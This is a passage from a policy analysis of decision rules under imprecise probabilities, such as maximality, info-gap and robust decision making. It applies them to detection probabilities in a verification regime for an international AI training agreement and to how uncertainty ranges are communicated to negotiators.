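- **Interval dominance** rejects an option if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of another option.
- **Maximality** rejects an option if one other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.
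- **E-admissibility** keeps an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set.

Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility all reject only the option of having no agreement. The first two reject it because it is worth 0, while the narrow agreement is worth at least 2.4. E-admissibility rejects it because it is best only when p is below 0.20, which is outside the range. Neither signed agreement beats the other throughout the range, because the difference between their values, 100p − 56, runs from −24 to 32.

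Interval dominance can keep an option that is worse at every p in the range. If testing raised the lower end of the range to 0.57, the broad agreement would be worth between 8.4 and 45.6 and the narrow one between 7.4 and 13.6. These intervals overlap, so interval dominance would keep both. But the broad agreement would be better for every p from 0.57 to 0.88, so maximality would reject the narrow one. Interval dominance would keep it because the rule compares the broad agreement at a low p with the narrow agreement at a high p, although p is the same for both.

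The advantage of interval dominance is speed. With 100 options, it requires calculating 200 bounds, compared with 9,900 for maximality. Because it never rejects an option that the other two rules would keep, Troffaes suggests using it as a first filter.

Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options, but not always when there are more. Suppose a compromise agreement is worth 60p − 27. It is better than the broad agreement if p is below 0.55 and better than the narrow one if p is above 0.575, so neither beats it everywhere and maximality keeps it. But it is never the best of the three, so E-admissibility rejects it. The rejection is sensible because a lottery with probability 0.4 of signing the broad agreement and 0.6 of signing the narrow one is worth 60p − 26.4, which is 0.6 more than the compromise whatever p is. A government might refuse to choose a treaty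 by lottery, which would weaken this argument. In Troffaes's example with six bets on a coin, E-admissibility leaves three bets, maximality four and interval dominance five.

Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all reject an option if another has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. All three also reduce to ordinary expected utility when the set contains only one distribution.

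Under the three rules that Troffaes compares, better evidence never lengthens the list of remaining options. He considers this an advantage, and notes that Γ-maximin usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance. But the three rules can leave several options, and a government must choose one, so it needs a further criterion. Levi, for example, would keep the E-admissible options and then apply another test that reflects the decision-maker's values. If that test is to choose the option with the best worst case, the government signs the narrow agreement.

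| Rule applied to the illustrative choice | Broad agreement | Narrow agreement | No agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 0.675 | 21 | 9.5 | 0 | Broad |
| Γ-maximin (lowest value) | −21.6 | 2.4 | 0 | Narrow |
| Γ-maximax (highest value) | 45.6 | 13.6 | 0 | Broad |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 24 | 32 | 45.6 | Broad |
| Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility | kept | kept | rejected | Broad or narrow |

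None of these disagreements is about the evidence, so more analysis of the same evidence can't remove them. More evidence could, but only if it showed which side of 0.56 the detection probability lies on. Iskandar recommends choosing the rule before seeing the results. An official who sees this table first can pick whichever rule supports the agreement they already wanted.

### How wrong the estimate can be

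Info-gap analysis, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a point estimate and a required outcome. An option's robustness is how wrong the estimate can be before the option fails to deliver that outcome. The decision-maker prefers the most robust option.

In the illustrative choice, let h be the largest possible error in the estimate of 0.675, so that p lies between 0.675 − h and 0.675 + h. If the government requires an expected value of at least 0, the broad agreement meets that requirement when p is at least 0.50. Its tolerance, the largest h at which it is still certain to meet the requirement, is therefore 0.675 − 0.50 = 0.175. The narrow agreement meets the requirement when p is at least 0.20, so its tolerance is 0.475.

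| Required expected value (illustrative) | Error the broad agreement tolerates | Error the narrow agreement tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 0.133 | 0.225 |
| 7.2 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.092 | fails at the estimate |
| 20 | 0.008 | fails at the estimate |

The narrow agreement is more robust if the government requires an expected value below 7.2, and the broad one is more robust if it requires more. At a required value of 10, the narrow agreement fails even if the estimate is exactly right, because its expected value is then only 9.5. The table also shows that requiring a higher expected value leaves less room for error in the estimate, with almost none left at a requirement of 20.

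Ben-Haim calls this approach robust-satisficing: the government sets a goal that is good enough and protects it against error, rather than seeking the highest value. This is useful when the goal is clear, such as not ending up worse off than without an agreement. When nobody can say what value to require, the choice of that value affects the decision in a way that is easy to miss, as the choice of a point estimate did before.

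#### Inspecting containers

The closest application to verification is in port security. In *Inspections to Avert Terrorism* (2005), Moffitt, Stranlund and Field considered how many shipping containers to inspect when one of them may hold a terrorist weapon but nobody knows the probability of an attack. Inspecting more containers always lowers the risk that an attack succeeds, but they found that it does not always make a policy more robust, where robustness means guaranteeing a minimum level of expected utility.

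The cost of inspection can produce this effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a missed weapon costs 1,000, inspecting a fraction x of the containers costs 100x², and the port wants its expected total cost to stay at or below 75. The highest probability of attack at which it meets this goal is

(75 − 100x²) / [1,000(1 − x)].

This is 7.5% with no inspections, 10% if the port inspects half the containers and 5.5% if it inspects 80%. Beyond half, each extra inspection uses more of the budget than the expected damage it prevents. Inspectors under an AI agreement would face the same trade-off if inspections disrupt legitimate work, so the regime with the highest detection probability might not be the one most likely to stay acceptable to its members.

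#### The objection that the search is only local

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, criticises info-gap analysis at length in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010). His main objection is that the method examines only values around the estimate, widening the range until it reaches the nearest value at which the decision fails. Under severe uncertainty the estimate may be a poor guess, so the values around it may be the wrong ones to examine.

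Suppose one plan works whenever p is at least 0.50, and another works unless p is between 0.55 and 0.60. If the estimate of p is 0.675, the first plan still works when the estimate is off by as much as 0.175, but the second is only sure to work for errors up to 0.075. The first plan therefore ranks higher in info-gap analysis, even though it fails over about a third of the range from 0.32 to 0.88 and the second fails over less than a tenth. If the estimate were 0.45, the second plan would rank higher.

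Sniedovich also denies that the method is new. For each size of error, the method tests whether the worst case for errors up to that size is acceptable. He says this makes it a simple instance of the maximin model that Abraham Wald introduced around 1940.

He makes a different complaint about the container study and two later papers that use the same approach. Their model measures the size of the whole set of possibilities in which a policy meets its goal, wherever in the range they lie. He considers this reasonable but not info-gap analysis, and in 2005 Moffitt, Stranlund and Field described their model as a generalisation of the theory. Measuring the whole set avoids the problem of a poor estimate. For a required value of 10, the broad agreement succeeds in 53% of the range from 0.32 to 0.88 and the narrow one in 32%, whereas standard info-gap analysis gives the narrow agreement no credit.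 However, counting every part of the range equally comes close to assuming a uniform distribution, which the evidence does not support either.

Ben-Haim's case for the method rests on its advantages over maximising expected utility. *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2019) applies it to dividing a defence budget between competing measures when a government knows very little about how likely a war is or how it would end. The paper concludes that robust-satisficing will usually be preferable in such conditions. This is a reasonable answer to someone who would maximise expected utility using the same poor estimate, but it does not address Sniedovich's view that the analyst should search the whole range.

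A defender of info-gap analysis could add that the whole range is not always available. To use maximin, someone must justify the lower end of 0.32, while info-gap tolerances require no outer limits. However, a government that learns that the broad agreement tolerates an error of 0.175 must still judge whether an error that large is likely, which requires some idea of the range.

The objection has little effect on the ranking in the illustrative choice. Each agreement fails only when p is too low, so for a required value of 0 and any estimate above 0.50, the narrow agreement tolerates an error 0.30 larger than the broad one does. The objection matters more when several uncertain quantities interact and errors in more than one direction can make an option fail, as they can for a regime with several layers.

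### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making searches across many possible futures instead of around one estimate. Researchers at RAND developed it for questions that no forecast can settle. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use sustainable development as an example, and propose asking which actions today would serve long-term interests instead of what the future will bring.

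The analyst proposes a plan, simulates how it performs in many futures, and looks for what the failures have in common. The plan's owners then revise it to address those failures and test it again. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) used this method to study which mix of munitions a military should buy, and found a strategy that was robust over a wide range of plausible futures.

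A small version for the illustrative regime sets the detection probability of each of the four layers to the bottom, midpoint or top of its interval, which gives 81 futures. If the layers are independent and the violator takes the weaker route, the narrow agreement has a positive value in all 81 futures, while the broad agreement has a negative value in 11.

In all 11 failures, whistleblowers expose only 10% of violations, and either national intelligence is at its lowest value or the chip features and network taps both are. A government worried about the broad agreement therefore needs evidence that the whistleblower programme is not close to useless, rather than evidence that every layer works well.

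This suggests a revised plan in which the government signs the narrow agreement with a clause that expands it to the broad one if staged violations show that whistleblowers expose at least 35%. If the tests give the right answer, this plan has a positive value in all 81 futures, though only about 0.7 in the worst. But in 8 of the 27 futures with poor whistleblowers, the other layers are good enough to make the broad agreement better, and the government gives up between about 5 and 17 in value by staying with the narrow one.

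The approach typically uses plans that change with circumstances. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, give the example of a safety valve in climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but limits the cost. An AI agreement could have a similar mechanism that tightens or relaxes its limits as the parties learn how well verification works.

The test covers only the futures that someone thought to include. All 81 assume that whistleblowers and national intelligence detect violations independently, and the revised plan can fail if they don't. Suppose whistleblowers expose 35% of violations, national intelligence finds 30%, and a common cause, such as effective counterintelligence, sometimes defeats both. If the probability of that common cause is 0.30, detection on the hidden route falls to 0.50, and if it is any higher, the broad agreement has a negative value. The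 next revision of the plan should therefore make expansion depend on a joint test of both layers.

Eleven failures in 81 futures do not mean a 14% chance of failure, because nothing shows that the futures are equally likely. The method identifies the conditions under which a plan fails, and people must then judge how seriously to take them. This may suit parties who distrust each other, since they can agree on what would make the plan fail without agreeing on how likely that is. Neither this method nor info-gap analysis is routine yet, and Kutej and Rass leave both, along with p-boxes, out of their main classification.

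### Elga's pair of bets

All these rules assume that it is reasonable to have imprecise beliefs in the first place. Elga argues that for a perfectly rational person it is not, because no acceptable rule connects such beliefs to choices. His argument uses two bets on a claim H, offered one straight after the other:

- **Bet A** loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- **Bet B** wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

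Suppose someone is offered two bets on whether the regime detects the violation, and knows only that the probability of detection is between 0.32 and 0.88. Bet A has an expected value between −$7 and $7, and Bet B between −$2 and $12. Someone who accepts both is certain to gain $5. Someone who judges each bet separately by its lowest expected value refuses both and gives up that $5.

With a precise probability this could not happen. Bet A is attractive if p is below 0.60 and Bet B if p is above 0.40, and every number is one or the other. Elga's argument against imprecise beliefs has three premises:

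1. A perfectly rational person accepts at least one of the bets, provided that they know in advance that both are coming, their opinion of H does not change in between, and they care only about money and value each dollar equally.
2. If imprecise beliefs can be perfectly rational, there is an acceptable rule for choosing on the basis of them.
3. Every such rule either permits refusing both bets, or dictates exact betting odds, or makes a choice depend on something irrelevant to it.

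It follows that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities. Elga supports the first premise by pointing out that, whatever happens, refusing both bets is worse than accepting both, and that the person can see this beforehand. He gives no further argument, but asks readers to imagine someone who refuses both and to agree that something has gone wrong.

The argument depends most on its third premise. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance, applied to one bet at a time, all make each bet optional and so permit refusing both. A rule that uses the midpoint of the range avoids this, but it defeats the purpose of having a range. Elga argues that if the evidence is too thin to support a probability of exactly 0.60, it is also too thin to require someone to pay exactly $60 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. The same objection applies to minimax regret in choices between two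 options, where it makes the same choice as the midpoint rule.

Elga considers three more elaborate rules. Under the first, choosing narrows a person's beliefs, so someone who refuses Bet A comes to think H likely and then accepts Bet B. But this lets actions change beliefs without evidence, like expecting rain because you put on a raincoat. Under the second, refusing Bet A commits the person to a plan to accept Bet B. Under the third, each refusal is acceptable but refusing both bets is not. Elga objects to the second and third rules because someone offered Bet B faces the same possible gains and losses whether or not they refused Bet A, so the earlier refusal should make no difference if they care only about money.

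#### Replies

Levi accepts that a rational person may refuse both bets. He sees no obligation to use the same distribution from the set in two separate decisions. Teddy Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet, and replied that "cowards may be rational". This reply amounts to rejecting the first premise outright, and it is hard to accept for someone who foresaw the certain gain.

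Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that someone with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of choices. One way is to choose among complete plans, which for the two bets are to accept both, accept only A, accept only B, or refuse both. Every rule in the earlier table rules out refusing both, because accepting both is better by $5 in every case. Only someone who takes each bet separately, without carrying out a plan made in advance, might refuse both. Elga replies that a plan gives no reason to act to someone who doesn't mind breaking it, but he acknowledges that other philosophers think it can be rational to stick to a plan because people who do so fare better.

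Elga has conceded the most damaging reply, which concerns maximin. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, last revised in substance in 2012, he considers someone who uses the rule and predicts their own later choices. If they accept Bet A, they will also want Bet B, since adding it raises their worst case from −$7 to a certain $5. If they refuse Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B and end with nothing. They therefore compare $5 with $0 and accept both bets. Seidenfeld had made this point to Elga in correspondence, and Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule in the same way in *Unsharp sharpness*. The claim that the two bets defeat every rule for imprecise beliefs is therefore too strong.

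Maximin has other drawbacks, however. Elga notes that it violates some classical axioms of decision theory and can require a person to pay to avoid relevant information. The Verifier that did better by not reading its chips' report had a similar problem.

Elga's argument is also about perfect rationality. He allows that maximin theories can instead describe how less than ideal people should use imprecise beliefs, and says his argument doesn't count against them on that reading. Governments are far from perfectly rational, and they rarely know which offers will follow the current one.

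But they do make related decisions in separate places, and the two bets show how this can go wrong. Bet B resembles a small agreement that helps if the regime detects a violation, and Bet A resembles defence spending that helps if it does not. A foreign ministry that judged the agreement by its worst case would refuse it, and a defence ministry that judged the spending the same way would refuse that too. Together, the two proposals are worth 5 whatever the detection probability is.

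## When a single number misleads negotiators

Negotiators often receive a single detection probability even when analysts know it only as a range. For the illustrative regime, that number would be 0.68. Leaving out the range can be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on the decision the number is meant to support.

### Testing a point estimate

Negotiators can test a point estimate by finding the detection probability at which the better choice changes and checking whether this threshold lies inside the range the evidence allows. If the threshold lies outside the range, every value in the range leads to the same choice and the point estimate is harmless. If it lies inside, the point estimate is misleading, because the evidence also allows values that would lead to a different choice.

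With independent layers, the illustrative regime's detection probability is between 0.32 and 0.88. If a violator would lose three times as much from being caught as it would gain from cheating, the deterrence threshold is 0.25. The whole range is above that, so a negotiator who sees only 0.68 correctly concludes that the regime deters cheating. If the loss equals the gain, the threshold is 0.50. The negotiator would still conclude that the regime deters cheating, but the detection probability could be as low as 0.32, and a violator would then expect to gain from cheating.

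The first conclusion also fails if the layers may not be independent. The range is then 0.20 to 1, which includes 0.25.

| Question for the government (illustrative) | Answer changes at | Is 0.68 harmless if the range is 0.32 to 0.88? | Is it harmless if the range is 0.20 to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the narrow agreement at least as good as none? | 0.20 | yes | yes |
| Does the regime deter if the loss is three times the gain? | 0.25 | yes | no |
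| Does the regime deter if the loss equals the gain? | 0.50 | no | no |
| Is the broad agreement better than the narrow one? | 0.56 | no | no |

The same number is harmless for some of these questions and misleading for others, so an analyst has to know what readers will use it for.

Negotiators who cannot narrow the range can sometimes move the threshold below it by raising the penalty. For the regime to deter violations throughout the range, the violator's loss from being caught must be more than about 2.2 times its gain if the layers are independent, and more than four times if their dependence is unknown. Raising the penalty from three times the gain to five would therefore be enough in both cases, without further testing, provided the violator believed the other parties would impose it.

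### Mistakes that a number can hide

A detection probability without a deadline can make the same regime look good or bad. If a violation is detected at a constant rate of 0.05 a month, an invented figure, the probability of detection is 26% within six months, 70% within two years and 95% within five. A supporter could quote 95% and a critic 26%, and both would be correct. Only the six-month figure matters for the illustrative violation, because the training run is over after that. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the national-security site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that finding a prohibited run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

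Negotiators need to define the size of the violation just as carefully. Daley considers an agreement that requires states to declare training runs above a set amount of computation. Its negotiators would have to decide what size of undeclared run the regime must detect, how quickly it must do so, and how to count a run spread over several sites.

A number can also include detection layers that the violator will never encounter. Combining all four illustrative layers gives a detection probability of 0.93, although the weaker route gives only 0.68. Reporting a range does not correct this mistake. If an analyst combined all four layers at the ends of their intervals, the range would be 0.52 to 0.999. That lies entirely above a threshold of 0.50, so the point estimate would wrongly pass the test. Negotiators should ask which layers a figure includes and whether one violation would encounter them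 all.

The assumption of independence is just as easy to miss, because the result doesn't show it. Six layers that each catch half of all violations will together catch 98% if they are independent, but only 50% if all six miss the same ones. The range of 0.32 to 0.88 also depends on independence, and anyone who quotes it should say so.

### Targets presented as performance

Officials may quote a design target as if it were a measurement. Nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's checks that states use nuclear material only as they have agreed, show how the two differ.

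The IAEA's inspection goal for a facility has a quantity component and a timeliness component. The quantity component covers the work inspectors must do to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity or more during an accounting period, and that the facility did not secretly produce or separate material for direct use in weapons. The timeliness component covers the regular checks needed to rule out a sudden diversion during the year. The IAEA's 2001 glossary, since replaced by a later edition, gave target detection times of one month for unirradiated direct-use material, three months for irradiated direct-use material and one year for material that needs further processing. Longer times could apply where the agency had concluded that a state had no undeclared material or activities.

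Planners choose the detection probability in such a plan first and then calculate how many items inspectors must check. The 2001 glossary lists 90% as the "high" level and 20% as the "low" one, and the 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50%. In the 2022 edition, the IAEA cautions that the probability achieved may be lower than the level chosen, because it also depends on how reliably the measurements identify a falsified item. Baker's 90% for samples of AI chips has the same limitation.

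Meeting the goal does not show that inspectors would catch 90% of diversions either. Under the 2001 definition, a facility's goal counted as fully attained once inspectors had satisfied all the relevant criteria and had resolved in time every anomaly involving a significant quantity or more. Attainment is a useful record of whether the agency did its planned work, but it covers only facilities the agency knows about and does not count diversions that inspectors missed.

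An AI agreement will need detection targets too, since inspectors cannot decide how many chips to sample without one. But a minister who reads that the regime aims for a 90% detection probability may wrongly tell parliament that it catches 90% of violations. In the illustrative regime with independent layers, 0.90 is higher than any value the evidence allows. To be 95% confident of a detection rate above 90%, even for staged violations, a Verifier would have to stage 29 and detect every one. A negotiator can check whether the 90% is a target or a measured rate by asking how many violations the Verifier has staged, who designed them and how many it caught.

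### When the range misleads

An opponent of an agreement can quote only the lower end of a range, and a supporter can quote only the upper end. For the illustrative regime with unknown dependence, the opponent could say that four out of five violations may escape, while the supporter could say that the regime may catch them all. The first claim describes the extreme case in which the layers perform as badly as their intervals allow and overlap as much as possible, and the second describes the opposite extreme, in which layers catch the violations that other layers miss.

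Opponents of a nuclear test ban used real uncertainty about detection to argue against it. A state can weaken the seismic signal of an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, but how well this works depends on the geology, the construction and the other signs that a cheat would leave. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents could choose the assumptions most favourable to evasion and treat any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Outside arms control, a journalist quoted by the National Academies gives the example of the tobacco industry, which argued that the health effects of smoking were uncertain.

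A lower bound is a reason to reject an agreement only if the alternative is better at that bound. Even at 0.20, the narrow illustrative agreement is worth as much as no agreement, so the lower bound counts against the broad agreement but does not justify rejecting the narrow one too.

Other ranges are too wide to help. If a negotiator asks whether the regime passes a threshold of 0.25, a range of 0.20 to 1 shows only that the evidence does not settle the question. It is more useful to also give the range of 0.32 to 0.88 and the assumption behind it, because the negotiator can then see that evidence of independence between the layers on each route would settle it.

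### Incredible certitude

In *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis*, the economist Charles Manski (2019) criticises "incredible certitude", the habit of reporting exact predictions that depend on unsupported assumptions and limited data. One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws would cost. In March 2017, the office and a congressional tax committee predicted that a health care bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. They acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but did not say how uncertain it was.

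Several practices that Manski describes could easily appear in arms control. In "dueling certitudes", two sides make contradictory predictions and neither expresses doubt. Two delegations might do this if one assumed that detection layers were independent and the other did not. "Wishful extrapolation" would include treating the detection of staged violations as proof that a hostile state's violations would be detected too. Researchers also sometimes replace the quantity that matters with another they can estimate precisely. An analyst would do this by quoting the share of chips traced instead of the probability of detection.

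In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski examines the reasons people give for reporting a single number. Consultants say that their clients need one because people cannot cope with uncertainty. Other defences are that considering one scenario makes a decision easier and that a shared figure helps people coordinate. Manski finds little evidence that people are generally unable to cope with uncertainty, and he thinks the other two defences apply only in limited circumstances.

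Coordination is probably the best of these defences in a negotiation, because delegations need common figures to draft a text, but they can agree on a range instead. Manski argues that conclusions can win wide agreement when they rest on weak assumptions, while strong assumptions provoke disputes. Two governments that would never agree on 0.68 might both accept a range of 0.32 to 0.88 if they assumed independence, or 0.20 to 1 if they did not.

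### How readers respond to ranges

Officials may worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a field experiment with 1,531 BBC News website readers.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a point estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 without mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the sentence made a statistically significant difference.

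Across all four online experiments, a numerical range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal statement of uncertainty reduced it by 0.55. The verbal statement also reduced trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range reduced it by 0.03, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, which used the more divisive topic of migration, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less but did not react differently to the uncertainty. On the BBC website, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% noticed the uncertainty but did not trust the number or the statisticians significantly less.

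In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, but participants did not see the number as significantly more or less certain. They may have had no way to judge whether a range was wide. Negotiators would have the same problem with an unfamiliar regime, so a report should list the decisions that change within the range as well as the range itself.

These participants were members of the public reading about official statistics, and nothing depended on their answers. *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* is closer to the present case. In three studies, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) gave participants mock intelligence forecasts that combined a written account of the evidence with either a single probability or a range. Participants noticed the extra uncertainty in the ranges. In hindsight, they tended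 to blame the forecaster less and find the source more credible if the forecast had given a range. In one of the studies, participants found a range more useful when the probability was high and a single number more useful when it was low.

The lower blame for giving a range benefits honest analysts, but it also gives cautious ones a reason to make the range wider than the evidence requires. Asking analysts to explain both ends of the range would help prevent this.

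Officials are more likely to make the opposite mistake. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. According to a summary by his university, Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), about 1,900 officials took part, and statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 60% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

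Errors of that size would matter a great deal if officials also supplied the detection probabilities for an agreement. Two independent layers that each catch 90% of violations together miss 1%, but they miss 16% if each actually catches 60%. The study did not cover verification layers, so it does not show that officials would be wrong by this much about them, but its results are a good reason to train officials before asking for estimates and to check their past accuracy.

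### A best estimate beside the range

A range without a best estimate leaves readers to guess where in the range the truth lies. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's prior beliefs about climate change and gun laws influenced how they interpreted ranges on those subjects. A negotiator who wants an agreement might similarly assume that the true chance of detection is near the top of the range, and one who opposes it might assume it is near the bottom. A best estimate makes both assumptions harder to defend.

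The third experiment by van der Bles and colleagues also supports giving both a number and a range. Participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Trust in the number was about the same as when the article gave no range. When the article gave only the range, trust fell by about half a point on the seven-point scale. Calling the figure "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it did not make readers see the number as more uncertain.

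Manski suggests that the Congressional Budget Office could use a similar format, publishing a low and a high figure, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the outcomes it considers possible. If it must also give a single prediction, it could use a convention to choose a number between the two.

The convention for choosing a best estimate should be explicit because it can affect the answer. For the illustrative regime, the midpoints of the layers' intervals give 0.68, which favours the broad agreement, while the midpoint of the regime's own range can be as low as 0.54, which favours the narrow one. A best estimate is useful for drafting and for comparing proposals, but when the range spans a threshold, negotiators should use the range to judge how much confidence to place in the estimate.

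### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence analysts have another way to avoid false precision. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards, they are supposed to state likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the assessment are. An analyst could say that national intelligence has a roughly even chance of detecting the illustrative violation, then add that confidence is moderate. For chip security features, the chance would also be roughly even, but confidence would be low.

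Words can be misunderstood, however. The directive defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, but readers often ignore such definitions and interpret the words their own way. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 924 participants that tested whether any of four ways of presenting the directive's terms would reduce this problem. "Low confidence" is also too vague for testing a point estimate, because it does not show whether the true probability could be on the other side of a threshold. The range from 0.32 to 0.88 extends from "unlikely" to "very likely" on the directive's scale.

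Some scholars and practitioners object to all explicit probabilities, arguing that they give subjective judgements an illusion of rigour. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues discussed this objection in an earlier study of the value of precision. It partly applies to bounds too, since 0.32 looks more exact than the judgements behind it. Rounding the range to 0.3 to 0.9 would make it look less exact without changing any answer in the table of decisions. A separate sentence about confidence is still worth including, because the width of a range is not a reliable measure of how much evidence supports it.

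### How much doubt to accept

No method for calculating a range can determine how much risk a government should accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections, which would also give each an opportunity to spy. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. According to Daley, neither number came from a technical expert, and each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty the government should accept. The two sides did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

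Daley thinks that the evidence is relevant. Instruments have detection limits, cheating has costs, and analysts can measure false-alarm rates. These facts narrow the range of reasonable positions, but governments must still choose among those that remain. Even the deterrence threshold depends on a judgement about the violator's gains and losses. The IAEA describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", although it expects better detection to increase deterrence.

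An analyst who reports only 0.32 "to be safe", or only 0.68, has made part of the government's choice for it. The choice also affects verification. Daley warns that a stricter standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. States may then restrict access, which leaves more uncertainty and prompts demands for an even stricter standard.

To slow this cycle, Daley recommends that the parties test ways of cheating before their positions harden, using assumptions about the violator agreed in advance. A trusted panel could keep sensitive methods secret while publishing its conclusions and uncertainty ranges. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks an AI agreement would need much shorter cycles of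 development and testing.

### A model statement of assurance

A verification body could put the range, its conditions and the best estimate in a short statement such as this one.

This statement of assurance covers an illustrative regime, and all its figures are invented. It assesses the probability of detecting an unapproved six-month training run on 10,000 H100-equivalents before the run ends. The violator may use a declared or a hidden data centre and will choose the one where detection is less likely. The assessment does not cover a run divided between the two. If the verification layers detect or miss violations independently, the probability of detection is between 0.32 and 0.88, with a best estimate of 0.68 based on the midpoint of each layer's interval. No test has shown that the layers are independent, and without that assumption the probability is between 0.20 and 1. The false-alarm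 rate is between 0.01 and 0.10 for each six-month reporting period. If the violator would lose three times as much by being caught as it could gain by cheating, the regime deters cheating at every probability in the first range but not at every probability in the second. If the loss would only equal the gain, the evidence does not show whether the regime deters. Confidence in these figures is low because they are judgements, not design targets or measured results, and nobody has tested the layers against a state that was trying to cheat. Uncertainty about whistleblower programmes affects the result most. If the layers are independent, learning the exact detection probability of these programmes would narrow the range by between 27% and 67%. Staging the same violations against all the layers on each route would help to show whether the layers are independent. The governments that are party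 to the agreement must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
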